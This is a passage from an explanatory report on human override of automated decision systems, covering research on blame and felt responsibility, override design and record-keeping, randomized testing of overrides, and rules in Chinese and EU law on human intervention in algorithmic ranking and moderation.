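The way blame was measured explains much of the disagreement with Nyilasy and colleagues. Participants had to divide a fixed 100 points, so any points they did not give the AI went to the employee. Suppose people would give an employee 40 units of blame whether the other party was a colleague or an AI, but would give the colleague 40 and the AI 20. The employee's share would be 50 per cent with the colleague and 67 per cent with the AI, although nobody blames the employee more. Leib and colleagues used both kinds of measure, and their results fit this explanation. Evaluators assigned selfish people a larger share of responsibility when the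 advice had come from AI than when it had come from a person, but punished them equally.

The type of wrongdoing may explain why Leib and colleagues found that advice shielded people from blame and Ozer and colleagues did not. A person who keeps the money does so knowingly, and advice makes the selfish idea seem less their own. The judge in Ozer's study made an honest prediction that went wrong, and the public expects judges to make up their own minds. The study designs may also explain the difference. Leib's evaluators judged all ten combinations of advice and behaviour and answered questions about the advice before each one, which made it hard to ignore, while Ozer's respondents each read a single story. No experiment varied the type of wrongdoing while keeping the rest of the design the same, so that explanation remains a guess. Both effects are small, at under 0.3 standard deviations.

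Of these findings, the weakest is that machines shield people from blame better than other people do. Ozer et al. and Leib et al. directly compared human and automated advice, using far larger samples than Feier's, and found no difference in blame or punishment.

Even if the public doesn't excuse judges for following an algorithm, Kentucky's judges had a reason for acting as if it would. A judge worries less about the average survey respondent than about a local reporter or election opponent, who may well ask why the court ignored a risk assessment. Judges may also misjudge the public. Feier's participants made little use of the leniency that machines seemed to offer, since 56 per cent delegated to the machine and 46 per cent to a person, a difference that chance could explain.

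### When people stop feeling responsible

People who operate a system may see their responsibility differently from how onlookers see it. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 participants watch videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one, but it never removed the right action. In the last video every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure before rating their responsibility.

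Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. Felt responsibility hardly differed among the latter three groups. Those with one action also felt that they understood the situation less and had done less to cause the crash. The number of options did not affect how responsible participants thought the AI's developer was.

Everyone could still override the AI by rejecting its last remaining option, but participants given only one option did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. They had the formal power to refuse but did not experience it as a choice. Participants restricted to two or four actions still felt responsible, but accuracy measurably improved only in the one-option group.

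This result can be reconciled with the bank vignettes, in which people took on more responsibility when they worked with an AI, if responsibility goes to whoever seems free to choose. The employee seemed freer than the AI, and in one vignette study this perception accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the employee's share of responsibility rose. The drone operator with one option had little freedom. A company could exploit this by adding an obviously hopeless second option, which might keep operators feeling responsible without giving them real control. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

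### The moral crumple zone

Operators may get the blame even when they had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and the people who designed and managed it.

One of Elish's cases involves a mistaken override. In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The automatic safety system started extra pumps, but the operators thought there was too much water and turned them off. Part of the core melted. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. But the control room had no gauge that showed the level of cooling water directly, so the operators had inferred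 it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the plant running despite knowing about problems with its filters.

In another case the operator failed to override. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had misidentified her, and Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. News coverage soon turned to the safety driver, who was seen on video glancing down before the crash. The local police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges.

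Elish argues that coverage and official reports tended to look no further than the operators, not that the operators were blameless. The Three Mile Island crew did turn off the pumps. Elish chose the cases, so they show that moral crumple zones exist but not how common they are. The Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s, is a counterexample. Newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of seeing that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about the accidents.

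Kentucky's judges could cite an official recommendation that others had written, whereas the only job of Uber's safety driver was to catch errors. People are easier to blame in the driver's position than in the judges', though neither Albright nor Elish tested this comparison. Platform reviewers can be in either position. A moderator who confirms a removal can cite the software's flag. But Facebook blamed its reviewers when it explained why the false Megyn Kelly story had trended, although managers had written the rule that let it through.

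### When the system takes the blame

An organization can also blame an algorithm for a choice its own staff made. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed "blaming the computer" among the barriers to accountability.

Cut-offs make it easy to present a human choice as an algorithm's, because a recommendation looks like the output of a calculation even though somebody had to choose the score at which it applies. In Kentucky, a cut-off that matched how often judges were already giving lenient bail would have recommended it for scores below 4. The legislature recommended it for scores below 14, which covered 90 per cent of cases. Either policy was compatible with the scores. The legislature did not disguise its choice, since it set the policy openly in a public law. Officials would have disguised it if they had chosen 14 in private and told the public that the algorithm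 recommended release.

Cut-offs can also move in the other direction. Albright cites David Hausman's study of immigration detention in the United States, where release rates fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their risk assessment. The predictions changed at the same time, so the study can't show how much of the fall was due to removing the recommendations. But a detainee who heard only that "the assessment did not recommend release" would not have known that officials had removed that option.

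Platforms have the same opportunity whenever they change a weight or threshold and attribute the result to the algorithm. Facebook came close to this when it presented its trending list as more automated but kept staff to review the topics.

It is unclear how well such excuses work. Feier's results suggest that people go easier on someone who hands a decision to a machine, while Ozer's respondents blamed the algorithm without blaming the judge any less. Neither experiment gave participants a false account of who had decided. Researchers could test this directly by showing readers the same removed story, telling some that software removed it and others that an editor did, and then revealing the truth to see whether the deception added to the blame.

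Companies that supply algorithms can instead blame the people who use them. When researchers found in 2019 that a widely used healthcare algorithm was racially biased, its developer replied that the recommendation was "just one of many data elements" for choosing which patients to refer for extra care. On this view, doctors who could have overridden the tool were responsible for the result. The Kentucky study weakens that defence, because it shows that a recommendation can change decisions substantially even when the people deciding have plenty of other information and can override it with a few words. If the hospital also defends a refusal by citing the score, neither it nor the developer accepts responsibility for the decision.

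## Designing the override: limits, reasons, records and audits

An organization that lets people override an automated system has to decide who may do it, how much they may change, whose approval they need, what reasons they must give, what it records and whom it tells. These choices affect how often people override and how good their overrides are. They also determine whether anyone can find the right person to question afterwards.

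### Who may override, and who must approve

Gaube and colleagues list what overseers need before they can step in: formal authority, relevant skills, willingness to act, an accurate picture of the situation, and coordination with anyone who shares the task. Overseers must also receive the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The framework includes a template for organizations to record each overseer's authority, the thresholds for acting, the reporting lines and how overseers will document their reasons.

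Gaube and colleagues applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two people formally responsible for oversight would each leave problems to the other.

Requiring a second approval can let more bad overrides through. Suppose a supervisor working alone catches 80 per cent of them. Two supervisors who check independently and just as carefully catch 96 per cent (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). But if each checks less carefully because the other is there, and catches only half, together they catch 75 per cent, which is less than one supervisor working alone. It is also harder to say who is responsible for the mistakes they miss.

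Organizations often require approval for one decision but not its opposite. In Allegheny County, for example, screeners need a supervisor's approval to leave a flagged call uninvestigated. This makes sense if missing a child in danger is the worse mistake, but it also makes investigating the easier choice when the flag is wrong. A platform that requires approval to restore a post, but not to confirm its removal, similarly pushes its moderators towards removal.

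The four trials suggest that the template helps people notice gaps in their plans, but they don't show that organizations using it catch more errors. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to test whether oversight works, partly because legal requirements are difficult to turn into measurements.

### Adjusting the score or the calculation

Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys tested how much control people should have over an algorithm in an experiment published in *The Accounting Review*. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*, from the business school where Cheng and Humphreys work, the researchers asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee. An algorithm recommended a high rating to some managers and a low one to others, and they could use the recommendation or rely on their own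 judgment. Some managers could not adjust the algorithm, some could adjust its final score, and some could change how much weight it gave to different parts of the customer feedback.

About 60 per cent of managers used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, compared with about 42 per cent when it recommended a low one. Their reluctance was linked to worry about damaging their relationship with the employee, not to a belief that the algorithm was flawed.

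Managers' choices about when to use the algorithm had brought back the leniency it was meant to remove. Suppose it rates 100 employees high and 100 low, and managers follow it for 60 of the first group and 42 of the second. Of the 102 ratings that then carry the algorithm's authority, 59 per cent are high, although it rated only half of the employees high. Checking those ratings one by one would not reveal the bias, because the algorithm did produce each of them. Detecting it requires comparing how often managers reject high and low ratings.

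Letting managers change the algorithm's weights raised their use of low ratings to 63 per cent, about the same as for high ratings. Letting them adjust the final score did not make them more willing to use a low rating. The researchers found that changing the weights made managers feel they understood the algorithm, and that this feeling, rather than a sense of autonomy, explained the increase. The abstract of *Using Algorithms to be Lenient*, which seems to be an earlier version of the study, reports the same pattern.

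If the researchers divided the managers evenly among the six combinations of rating and control, each group had only about 40 people, so a figure of 63 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

A manager can also use an algorithm and still rate someone inaccurately. Suppose customers give an employee 8 out of 10 for politeness and 3 for speed. With equal weights the score is 5.5, but a manager who weights politeness at 80 per cent and speed at 20 gets 7.0. This is as lenient as raising the score to 7.0 by hand, but the leniency is harder to see because it looks like a calculation. An organization could reduce this risk by letting managers experiment with the weights and then agree on one set for all staff before anyone sees the scores. The experiment did not test that arrangement, so managers might not understand or trust shared weights as much as their own.

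### Setting limits in advance

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that the person in charge of an AI agent should write the rules beforehand, including the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. That person should then inspect the logs and revise the rules. Agents carry out long series of actions, such as handling dozens of emails an hour. Approving every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and reviewing overall patterns later is too coarse to prevent some harms.

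Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets the rules must answer for what the agent does, even when not at fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. If the same principle applied to rankings, a manager who changed a weight would owe an explanation to an outlet that lost most of its readers as a result, even if the manager had never thought about that outlet. This would close one of the gaps between rule-level and item-level overrides, since people are usually asked to explain only item-level ones. The argument is philosophical, and they offer no evidence that people who set rules in advance oversee systems better.

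Advance limits can also apply to single items. An editor might be allowed to move a story up by no more than six places, or to pin it for no more than four hours. By the exposure formula, moving a story from tenth place to fourth adds 0.14 units of attention, while moving it to first adds 0.71. A cap on places therefore prevents most of the damage from a bad pin, but it also blocks most of the benefit when a story belongs first. A time limit blocks less of that benefit, because an editor who still wants the story there can renew the pin.

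Limits can also change how people see their job. In the drone experiment, operators whom the AI left with a single option felt less responsible for the crash. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) examined a milder restriction in four workshops, in which 12 people who had graded student work checked an AI's marks. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading everything, which they found inefficient and frustrating.

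The participants then designed interfaces that would keep them from slipping back into grading. Two of the four groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer. Some designs let the overseer ask the AI to re-evaluate an answer but did not let them change the mark directly. Faas and colleagues drew up twelve design considerations from the workshops and from research on job satisfaction. These considerations include a varied task, feedback on what an intervention achieved, and a clear division between the overseer's work and the AI's.

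The study did not measure whether any of the designs helped people find more errors, and some might make oversight worse. Without an "accept" button, nobody can tell whether an overseer checked an unchanged mark or skipped it. Some participants wanted to concentrate on students who had narrowly failed. One felt bad about lowering marks, and another reasoned that "too many points do not hurt the student". If overseers check only narrow fails, they can turn fails into passes but not passes into fails, so the pass rate will rise even if the AI's marks were too high as often as too low. An interface that also showed narrow passes would avoid this, though overseers might be as reluctant to fail those students as Lin's managers were to use low ratings.

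### Explaining the recommendation

Designers often show reviewers why a system made its recommendation, hoping this will help them spot mistakes. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 600 members of the public. Participants read 14 short biographies, each with an AI recommendation, and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The AI mislabelled six people, all in line with gender stereotypes. It labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

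Everyone saw the same recommendations, but one group saw no explanation. For a second group, the interface highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty", as the basis for the recommendation. For a third, it highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband".

Accuracy was 59.5 per cent without explanations, 56.9 per cent with job-related words and 58.0 per cent with gendered words, and these differences could be due to chance. The AI alone would have scored 57 per cent. Overriding a yes-or-no decision either corrects an error or creates one, so accuracy this close to the AI's means that only about half of the overrides were right in each group.

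Explanations changed which recommendations people rejected. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's University of Texas summary of the study, reports that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override when explanations showed gendered words than when they showed job-related ones. They tended to reject a recommendation that a woman was a teacher, whether or not she was one. Without explanations, participants wrongly labelled 41 per cent of women professors as teachers, compared with 22 per cent of men professors. Gendered words narrowed that gap from 19 points to 10, while job-related words widened it. Decisions with gendered words were fairer by this measure because errors shifted between groups, but people were no better at finding them.

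People who thought the AI was least fair overrode 52 per cent of its recommendations, compared with 31 per cent among those who thought it most fair, but the proportion of good overrides was the same in both groups. A supplier could therefore lower the override rate by highlighting harmless-looking words, without changing any recommendations. The participants were not professional recruiters, and the researchers chose biographies that made the AI wrong 43 per cent of the time, so the effects may be larger or smaller in a real office.

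A smaller experiment by Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had more encouraging results. The researchers asked 48 non-experts to grant or refuse parole, and gave the same criminal histories to people of different races and sexes so that differences in criminal history could not explain a gap in the decisions. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. When participants had the charts, their decisions showed less sex and ethnic bias than when they decided alone, and their task performance improved.

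However, the recommendations were balanced by design, and adding the charts improved fairness only marginally beyond that. The researchers also generated the charts with random numbers, so participants were reacting to a warning about bias rather than a real model's bias. Both experiments suggest that information about bias can change people's decisions, but neither shows that it helps them identify which recommendations are wrong.

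### Asking the person for reasons

A written reason gives other people something to question, but writing it takes time and may discourage editors from overriding the ranking at all. Suppose editors are considering 100 overrides, of which 60 would be right and 40 wrong. Making them all would fix 20 more errors than it added. If a long form deterred 30 per cent of both kinds, 42 right and 28 wrong overrides would remain, and the net gain would fall to 14. The form helps only if it deters wrong overrides at a much higher rate than right ones. If it stopped 20 per cent of the right overrides and 60 per cent of the wrong ones, the net gain would rise to 32.

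A longer form doesn't guarantee fewer bad overrides. The TikTok employees who boosted their spouses' videos had more reason to finish a form than a colleague helping a stranger would. A better form would ask questions that are easy to answer for a good override and awkward for a bad one. Overrides seem to help when people have relevant information that the software lacks, so the form could ask what the editor knows that the software doesn't. It could also ask whether the editor has any connection to the item.

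The reason for an override also has to be specific. Judges in Kentucky could reject a recommendation with a phrase such as "flight risk", which fits almost any defendant. A menu of standard reasons has the same weakness, although it makes overrides quicker and easier to count.

### What the record must hold

The record of an override should let a later reader tell what the system produced and what a person changed. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes a general test for records of disputed decisions. A record is sufficient if it is true and if someone who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it as far as possible and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. The table answers them for an invented case in which an editor pins a story that the software ranked tenth.

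| Question | Record for the pinned story |
|---|---|
| What did someone claim, and who? | The duty editor claimed that a report on a hospital closure should lead the homepage |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | The software predicted few clicks, but the editor thought the closure mattered to local patients |
| What material did the decision rest on? | The software's full list and scores at 9.10 a.m., the model version, the article, and the hospital's statement |
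| Who or what decided? | The duty editor, by name |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Editors may pin news about essential services, and this hospital has the area's only emergency department |
| What was the result, where and for how long? | First place on the national homepage from 9.12 a.m. to 1.12 p.m. |
| What does the result not establish? | That the story was popular or that the software recommended it |
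| What must stay true? | The hospital has not reversed its decision |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | The software's ranking, yes, from the saved scores; the editor's judgment, no |
| How can someone challenge it? | Write to the standards editor about a factual error or a conflict of interest |

The record lists the software's ranking as part of the material and the editor as the person who decided. Brandes separates the two because a model's output is only evidence until someone adopts it. A log containing only the final order doesn't distinguish them, while one containing only "pinned by user 381" omits what readers would otherwise have seen. The publisher has to save the software's list when the editor overrides it, since the scores may have changed within minutes.

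Brandes developed the ten questions using decisions about single objects, such as a label in a dataset or an image for a campaign, so none of them covers how changing one item's rank affects the others. In the example, nine stories each dropped a place, and the one that had been first lost 37 per cent of its exposure. A ranking record should therefore include the complete list before and after the change.

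A complete record can still be false. Brandes rewrote the record of a split decision to show that everyone had agreed, and it passed all four automated checks designed for such records. Only comparison with a log that the decision-maker did not write would reveal the change. The ranking software should therefore make its own entry, which editors cannot alter, whenever someone pins a story. Timing also matters, because a reason written after a complaint may be an excuse. One of Brandes's checks flags any record made more than 24 hours after the decision.

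People also fill in forms without giving the information requested. Brandes examined 25 real statements that platforms had filed under EU law. Eighteen did not explain in words why the item broke the rule, and one had the French word for "empty" in a required field. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its grading, so the exact count is uncertain. Brandes has not tested whether a sufficient record helps readers understand or challenge decisions better than an ordinary one does.

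### Who learns about the override

Telling readers is the simplest protection against laundering, and the German label test suggests that it need not cost a publisher any clicks.

People whose items lose out to an override also have an interest in knowing about it. A publisher can hardly notify the author of every story that drops one place, but it could publish a list of pins and removals online, with times and reasons. Some evidence has to stay private, and Brandes points out that one decision can have a full record for the person affected and a shorter one for the public. Platforms fairly object that details of their filters would help spammers. That is a reason to withhold a threshold, but not to conceal that a person made the decision.

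Publishing decisions can also distort them. Moderators will expect criticism for removing too much if only removals are published, and for leniency if only posts that staff chose to keep are published. Publishing a random sample of both would avoid favouring either choice.

### Withholding overrides at random

Records show who made an override and why, but not whether it improved anything. A publisher can find out by applying an override for a random half of viewers and showing the software's version to the rest. This is ordinary randomized testing applied to overrides, and it involves four steps:

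1. Choose the measure before the test, such as the share of viewers who open any article about public affairs.
2. Assign each viewer at random to one version, and keep them on it for the whole test.
3. Log both lists for every viewer, the one they saw and the one they would otherwise have seen.
4. Compare the two groups on the chosen measure.

The measure should cover the whole page. A pin nearly always raises clicks on the pinned story, so counting only those clicks would make almost every pin look like a success.

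The number of viewers required depends on the size of the effect:

viewers per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two groups, and 7.85 is the usual constant for a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Detecting a rise from 10 to 11 per cent takes about 15,000 viewers per group. Detecting a rise from 10 to 10.5 per cent takes about 58,000, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. A small site can't test a single pin this way, but if 3,000 people see each pin, it could combine ten similar pins to reach 15,000 per group and find out whether such pins help on average. It would need somewhat more if many of the same people return each time.

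The two versions must not influence each other either. If the software learns from everyone's clicks, the extra clicks from people who saw the pin will push the story up for those who did not, and the test will understate the pin's effect. The publisher can prevent this by ranking each group's page using only that group's clicks.

Some overrides should never go through such a test. If a moderator removes a credible threat, instructions for making a weapon or an intimate image posted without consent, showing it to half the audience would cause the harm the removal was meant to prevent. Withholding an evacuation notice from half the audience would also be dangerous. For these decisions, the platform can give a random sample of cases to a second reviewer who doesn't know what the software or the first reviewer decided. This measures agreement between reviewers, not the effect on viewers, but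 it exposes nobody to danger.

### Checking agreement too

An organization that records and reviews only overrides makes it safer for staff to agree with the software, even when they think it is wrong. Suppose a moderator handles 1,000 outputs and overrides 50. If the platform requires a reason for each override, it gets 50 explanations and none for the other 950 decisions. If it also asks for reasons on a random 5 per cent of agreements, it gets about 48 more, which almost doubles the paperwork. But the moderator must still explain every override, while each agreement has only a one-in-20 chance of needing an explanation. The software could instead log every decision automatically, and the platform could ask for reasons on the same random share of overrides and agreements. That would remove the incentive to agree, though a 5 per cent sample would then include only two or three of the 50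 overrides.

For serious decisions such as closing an account, organizations should probably require a reason every time, whether the moderator agrees with the software or not. This takes more work, but the organization can reduce the burden by using software for fewer of those decisions or giving each moderator fewer cases. For routine decisions, requiring reasons in a small random sample of agreements and disagreements is enough to show whether moderators are reading what they approve, as long as they can't tell in advance which cases will be sampled.

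## What the law requires of human override

Organizations can mostly choose whether to adopt the safeguards described above, but some laws require a person to take part in automated decisions. Chinese regulators use human intervention to put approved content in front of readers. EU lawmakers mainly use it to catch mistakes and to give affected people someone to complain to. American law requires little human intervention from platforms, but the amount of human judgment behind a ranking can affect whether the ranking counts as the platform's own speech.

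### Manual intervention as a duty in China

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022 and cover personalized feeds, ranked lists and search filters. Article 11, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), requires companies to set up "mechanisms for manual intervention" and to "vigorously" present information that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages, hot searches, topic lists and pop-up windows, which get the most attention.

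An editor who moves an official story up a hot-search list is therefore doing what the law requires. Under Article 11, the government decides what a correct list looks like, so an override counts as a correction if it brings the list closer to official values, regardless of what people are searching for.

Article 14 seems to forbid the same conduct. Companies may not use algorithms to manipulate topic lists, control hot searches or "over-recommend" items in order to influence public opinion or evade supervision. The two articles are compatible only if promoting official values does not count as manipulation. A company that reserved places on its list for state news would be following Article 11, but secretly selling those places would presumably break Article 14. The rules do not define "mainstream value orientations", so officials have wide discretion to decide which interventions are allowed.

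A company that breaks Article 14 and refuses to correct the problem faces a fine of only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Regulators can also suspend its information updates, a much greater threat to a service like Weibo. The regulator had already shut Weibo's Hot Search List for a week in 2020.

Article 16 requires companies to publicize the basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms of their algorithms. In August 2025 Beijing's internet regulator ordered platforms under its supervision to do so, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025). The first group included the video apps Douyin and Kuaishou, the search company Baidu, Weibo, the delivery service Meituan and the ride-hailing service Didi. The regulator displays their statements on its WeChat account.

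Article 16 covers how the algorithm works but not the interventions that Article 11 requires. Someone could read every published principle and still not know whether staff had placed a particular topic on the list. The disclosure could even make the list look more neutral than it is, because it describes the formula but omits the staff's role.

Users can switch off personalized recommendations, but that would not remove a topic that staff had placed on everyone's list. Companies must also let users complain and must set time limits for replying, but the rules do not require a person to decide the complaint.

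### Explanations and appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 regulates online platforms. Article 17, in the official text from the Council of the European Union, requires a "statement of reasons" whenever a platform restricts a user's post or account because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. The duty covers demotion as well as removal, and it applies however the platform made the decision. The statement must include

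- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long
- the facts the platform relied on
- any use of software to find the content or make the decision
- the law or term at issue, and why the content breaks it
- how the user can challenge the decision.

Most overrides that change a ranking fall outside this duty. If an editor pins one story and nine others drop a place, nobody has accused those nine of breaking a rule, so their authors get no statement. Authors also get no statement when a platform lowers a ranking weight and a whole class of posts loses its audience. Even when Article 17 applies, the user learns whether software was involved but not who reviewed the post or for how long.

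Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The first decision can therefore be fully automated, and a human must be involved only after someone complains. The article does not say how independent or thorough the review must be, so a reviewer who spends five seconds approving the software's rejection of an appeal might satisfy it. Users who lose can go to a certified out-of-court body, but its decisions do not bind the platform.

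Article 27 requires a platform to set out in its terms the main parameters of its recommender system, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If the platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, it must let users switch between them. It does not have to publish weights, and the article does not mention manual boosts. TikTok could argue that heating, at 1 to 2 per cent of daily views, is not among its most significant criteria, even though it may be the main reason the heated videos were widely seen.

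### What the Transparency Database shows

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Each statement indicates whether the decision was fully, partly or not at all automated. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counts 3.80 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months, and the platforms reported 43 per cent of the decisions, about 1.6 billion, as fully automated.

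People did not necessarily make the other 57 per cent. A decision can be labelled "partly automated" whether a moderator studied a post that software had flagged or approved a hundred removals with one click. Platforms also use the labels differently. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) showed this by comparing 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the same companies' published summary reports.

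| Platform | Its individual statements | Its summary report |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91% fully automated | A similar picture |
| Facebook and Instagram | None fully automated | Extensive automation |
| Pinterest | 99% partly automated | Very high levels of full automation |
| X | Almost none automated | 20.9 million actions under its own terms, none of which appear in the database |

X filed about 218,000 statements, nearly all on synthetic media. It reported that people had made almost every decision without software and on the same day the post appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

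These labels make a large difference to the total. Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest filed about 406 million statements in that half-year. If they filed as many in the period the Commission counts, and all of them should have been labelled "fully automated", the fully automated share would be about 54 per cent instead of 43. That is an upper limit, because people surely made some of those decisions. With this much uncertainty, nobody can tell from the database how many decisions people make.

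*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) studied 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023 and found that X reported no automation. Of the statements, 99.8 per cent cited the platform's terms and 0.2 per cent cited illegality. The database format had no place for information on how to appeal, although Article 17 requires platforms to give it to users.

The law also does not specify how detailed a reason must be. Article 17 requires statements "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", but *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that this phrase has no benchmark, which leaves the level of detail to the platforms. In most submissions, platforms state little more than that the content broke their terms. Brandes did not examine the explanations sent to users, which may be fuller.

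The database is also poor at showing when a platform changes its rules. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed 1.58 billion statements from the months around the June 2024 European elections and found no meaningful change in how platforms reported their moderation. The platforms may have changed little, or the reporting format may not have captured what they changed. If a platform lowered its threshold for removing election hoaxes, the database would not record the new threshold, only some extra statements among hundreds of millions.

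The DSA also requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is, which should help show how much work there is for human reviewers. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.0000 but a recall of 0.52, meaning that its software caught about half of the violations. Both figures can be correct when few posts break the rules. If ten posts in 10,000 do, and the software catches five without acting on any harmless ones, it is right about 9,995 posts, or 99.95 per cent. Facebook's precision was 0.96, so about one in 25 of the posts its software acted on was harmless. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' posts and 0.9996 for advertisements. This gap probably reflects different ways of counting more than different software.

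### Human oversight in the AI Act

The DSA requires human involvement only after a complaint. The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, requiring people to oversee them while they are in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (the company that supplies the system) must design it so that an overseer can understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

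Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, say that the Act is, to their knowledge, the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, not algorithm aversion, and they warn that suppliers may therefore design systems that encourage people to override too much. The bail evidence suggests that this could do real harm.

The deployer, the organization that uses the system, also has duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when the system is being used on them.

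This division of duties does not match the causes of automation bias. Suppose a supplier sells a hiring tool with a clear warning about over-reliance, and an employer then gives each recruiter 400 applications a day, which leaves about 70 seconds for each. Only the employer controls that workload, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Articles 14 and 26, read together, should oblige employers to deal with the causes they control. They also argue that the supplier should have to show that its warnings work, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and an ignored warning does not provide it.

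Proving a breach would be hard, because one wrong decision does not show that the reviewer relied too much on the software, and re-running the case as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could check time stamps for signs that reviewers were not paying attention.

There is also often no agreed right answer. In an example from the research literature, a supplier says its tool should select people from any group at a rate at least 80 per cent of that for the most successful group. The tool then selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. An overseer may still call this fair, since selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. It would be hard to tell whether that overseer had used good judgment or simply deferred to the tool.

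None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, but a law postponing them, reproduced as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect six days earlier. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 6*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery.

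### Which rankings are high-risk

A system's intended use decides whether it is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", and that a supplier cannot escape the rules by adding a person to the process. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants therefore cannot avoid the duties by leaving the final decision to a recruiter. Systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, or improve work a person has already finished, are exempt unless they build profiles of people.

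| Ranking or score | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Ranking job candidates or matching them with vacancies | Yes |
| Choosing which users see a job advertisement | Yes |
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Scoring a company's creditworthiness from business data | No |
| Deciding which emergency calls to answer first | Yes |
| Targeting political advertisements, including with specialized recommender systems | Yes |
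| Ordering a social media feed or a news homepage | Not on the list |

The account of the entries on hiring and job advertisements relies on the law firm ADVANT Nctm's summary of the draft in *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Annex III list is exhaustive, so a ranking that is not on it is not high-risk under that annex. The European Parliament proposed in 2023 to add the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms, but the final law left them out.

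A feed could still qualify if its supplier intended it to influence an election. The test is purpose, so a tool built to target political advertisements would qualify even if it persuaded nobody, but a general feed that happened to sway many voters would not. The draft adds that media outlets will often be outside its scope. The feeds and front pages that most people see every day therefore need no trained overseer under Article 14, though those on platforms are subject to the DSA's weaker duties.

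### When a person's involvement changes the legal result

Under EU data protection law, unlike the AI Act, human involvement can change which rules apply. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that seriously affect a person if they are "based solely on automated processing", so an organization could try to avoid the restriction by having an employee sign off on every score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited this workaround in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. A formal human decision at the end therefore no longer avoids the restriction if the score has in practice settled the matter.

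In the United States, the legal question is usually whether a ranking is speech. The First Amendment stops the government from dictating what a speaker says, and Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act shields websites from liability for information that other people provide.

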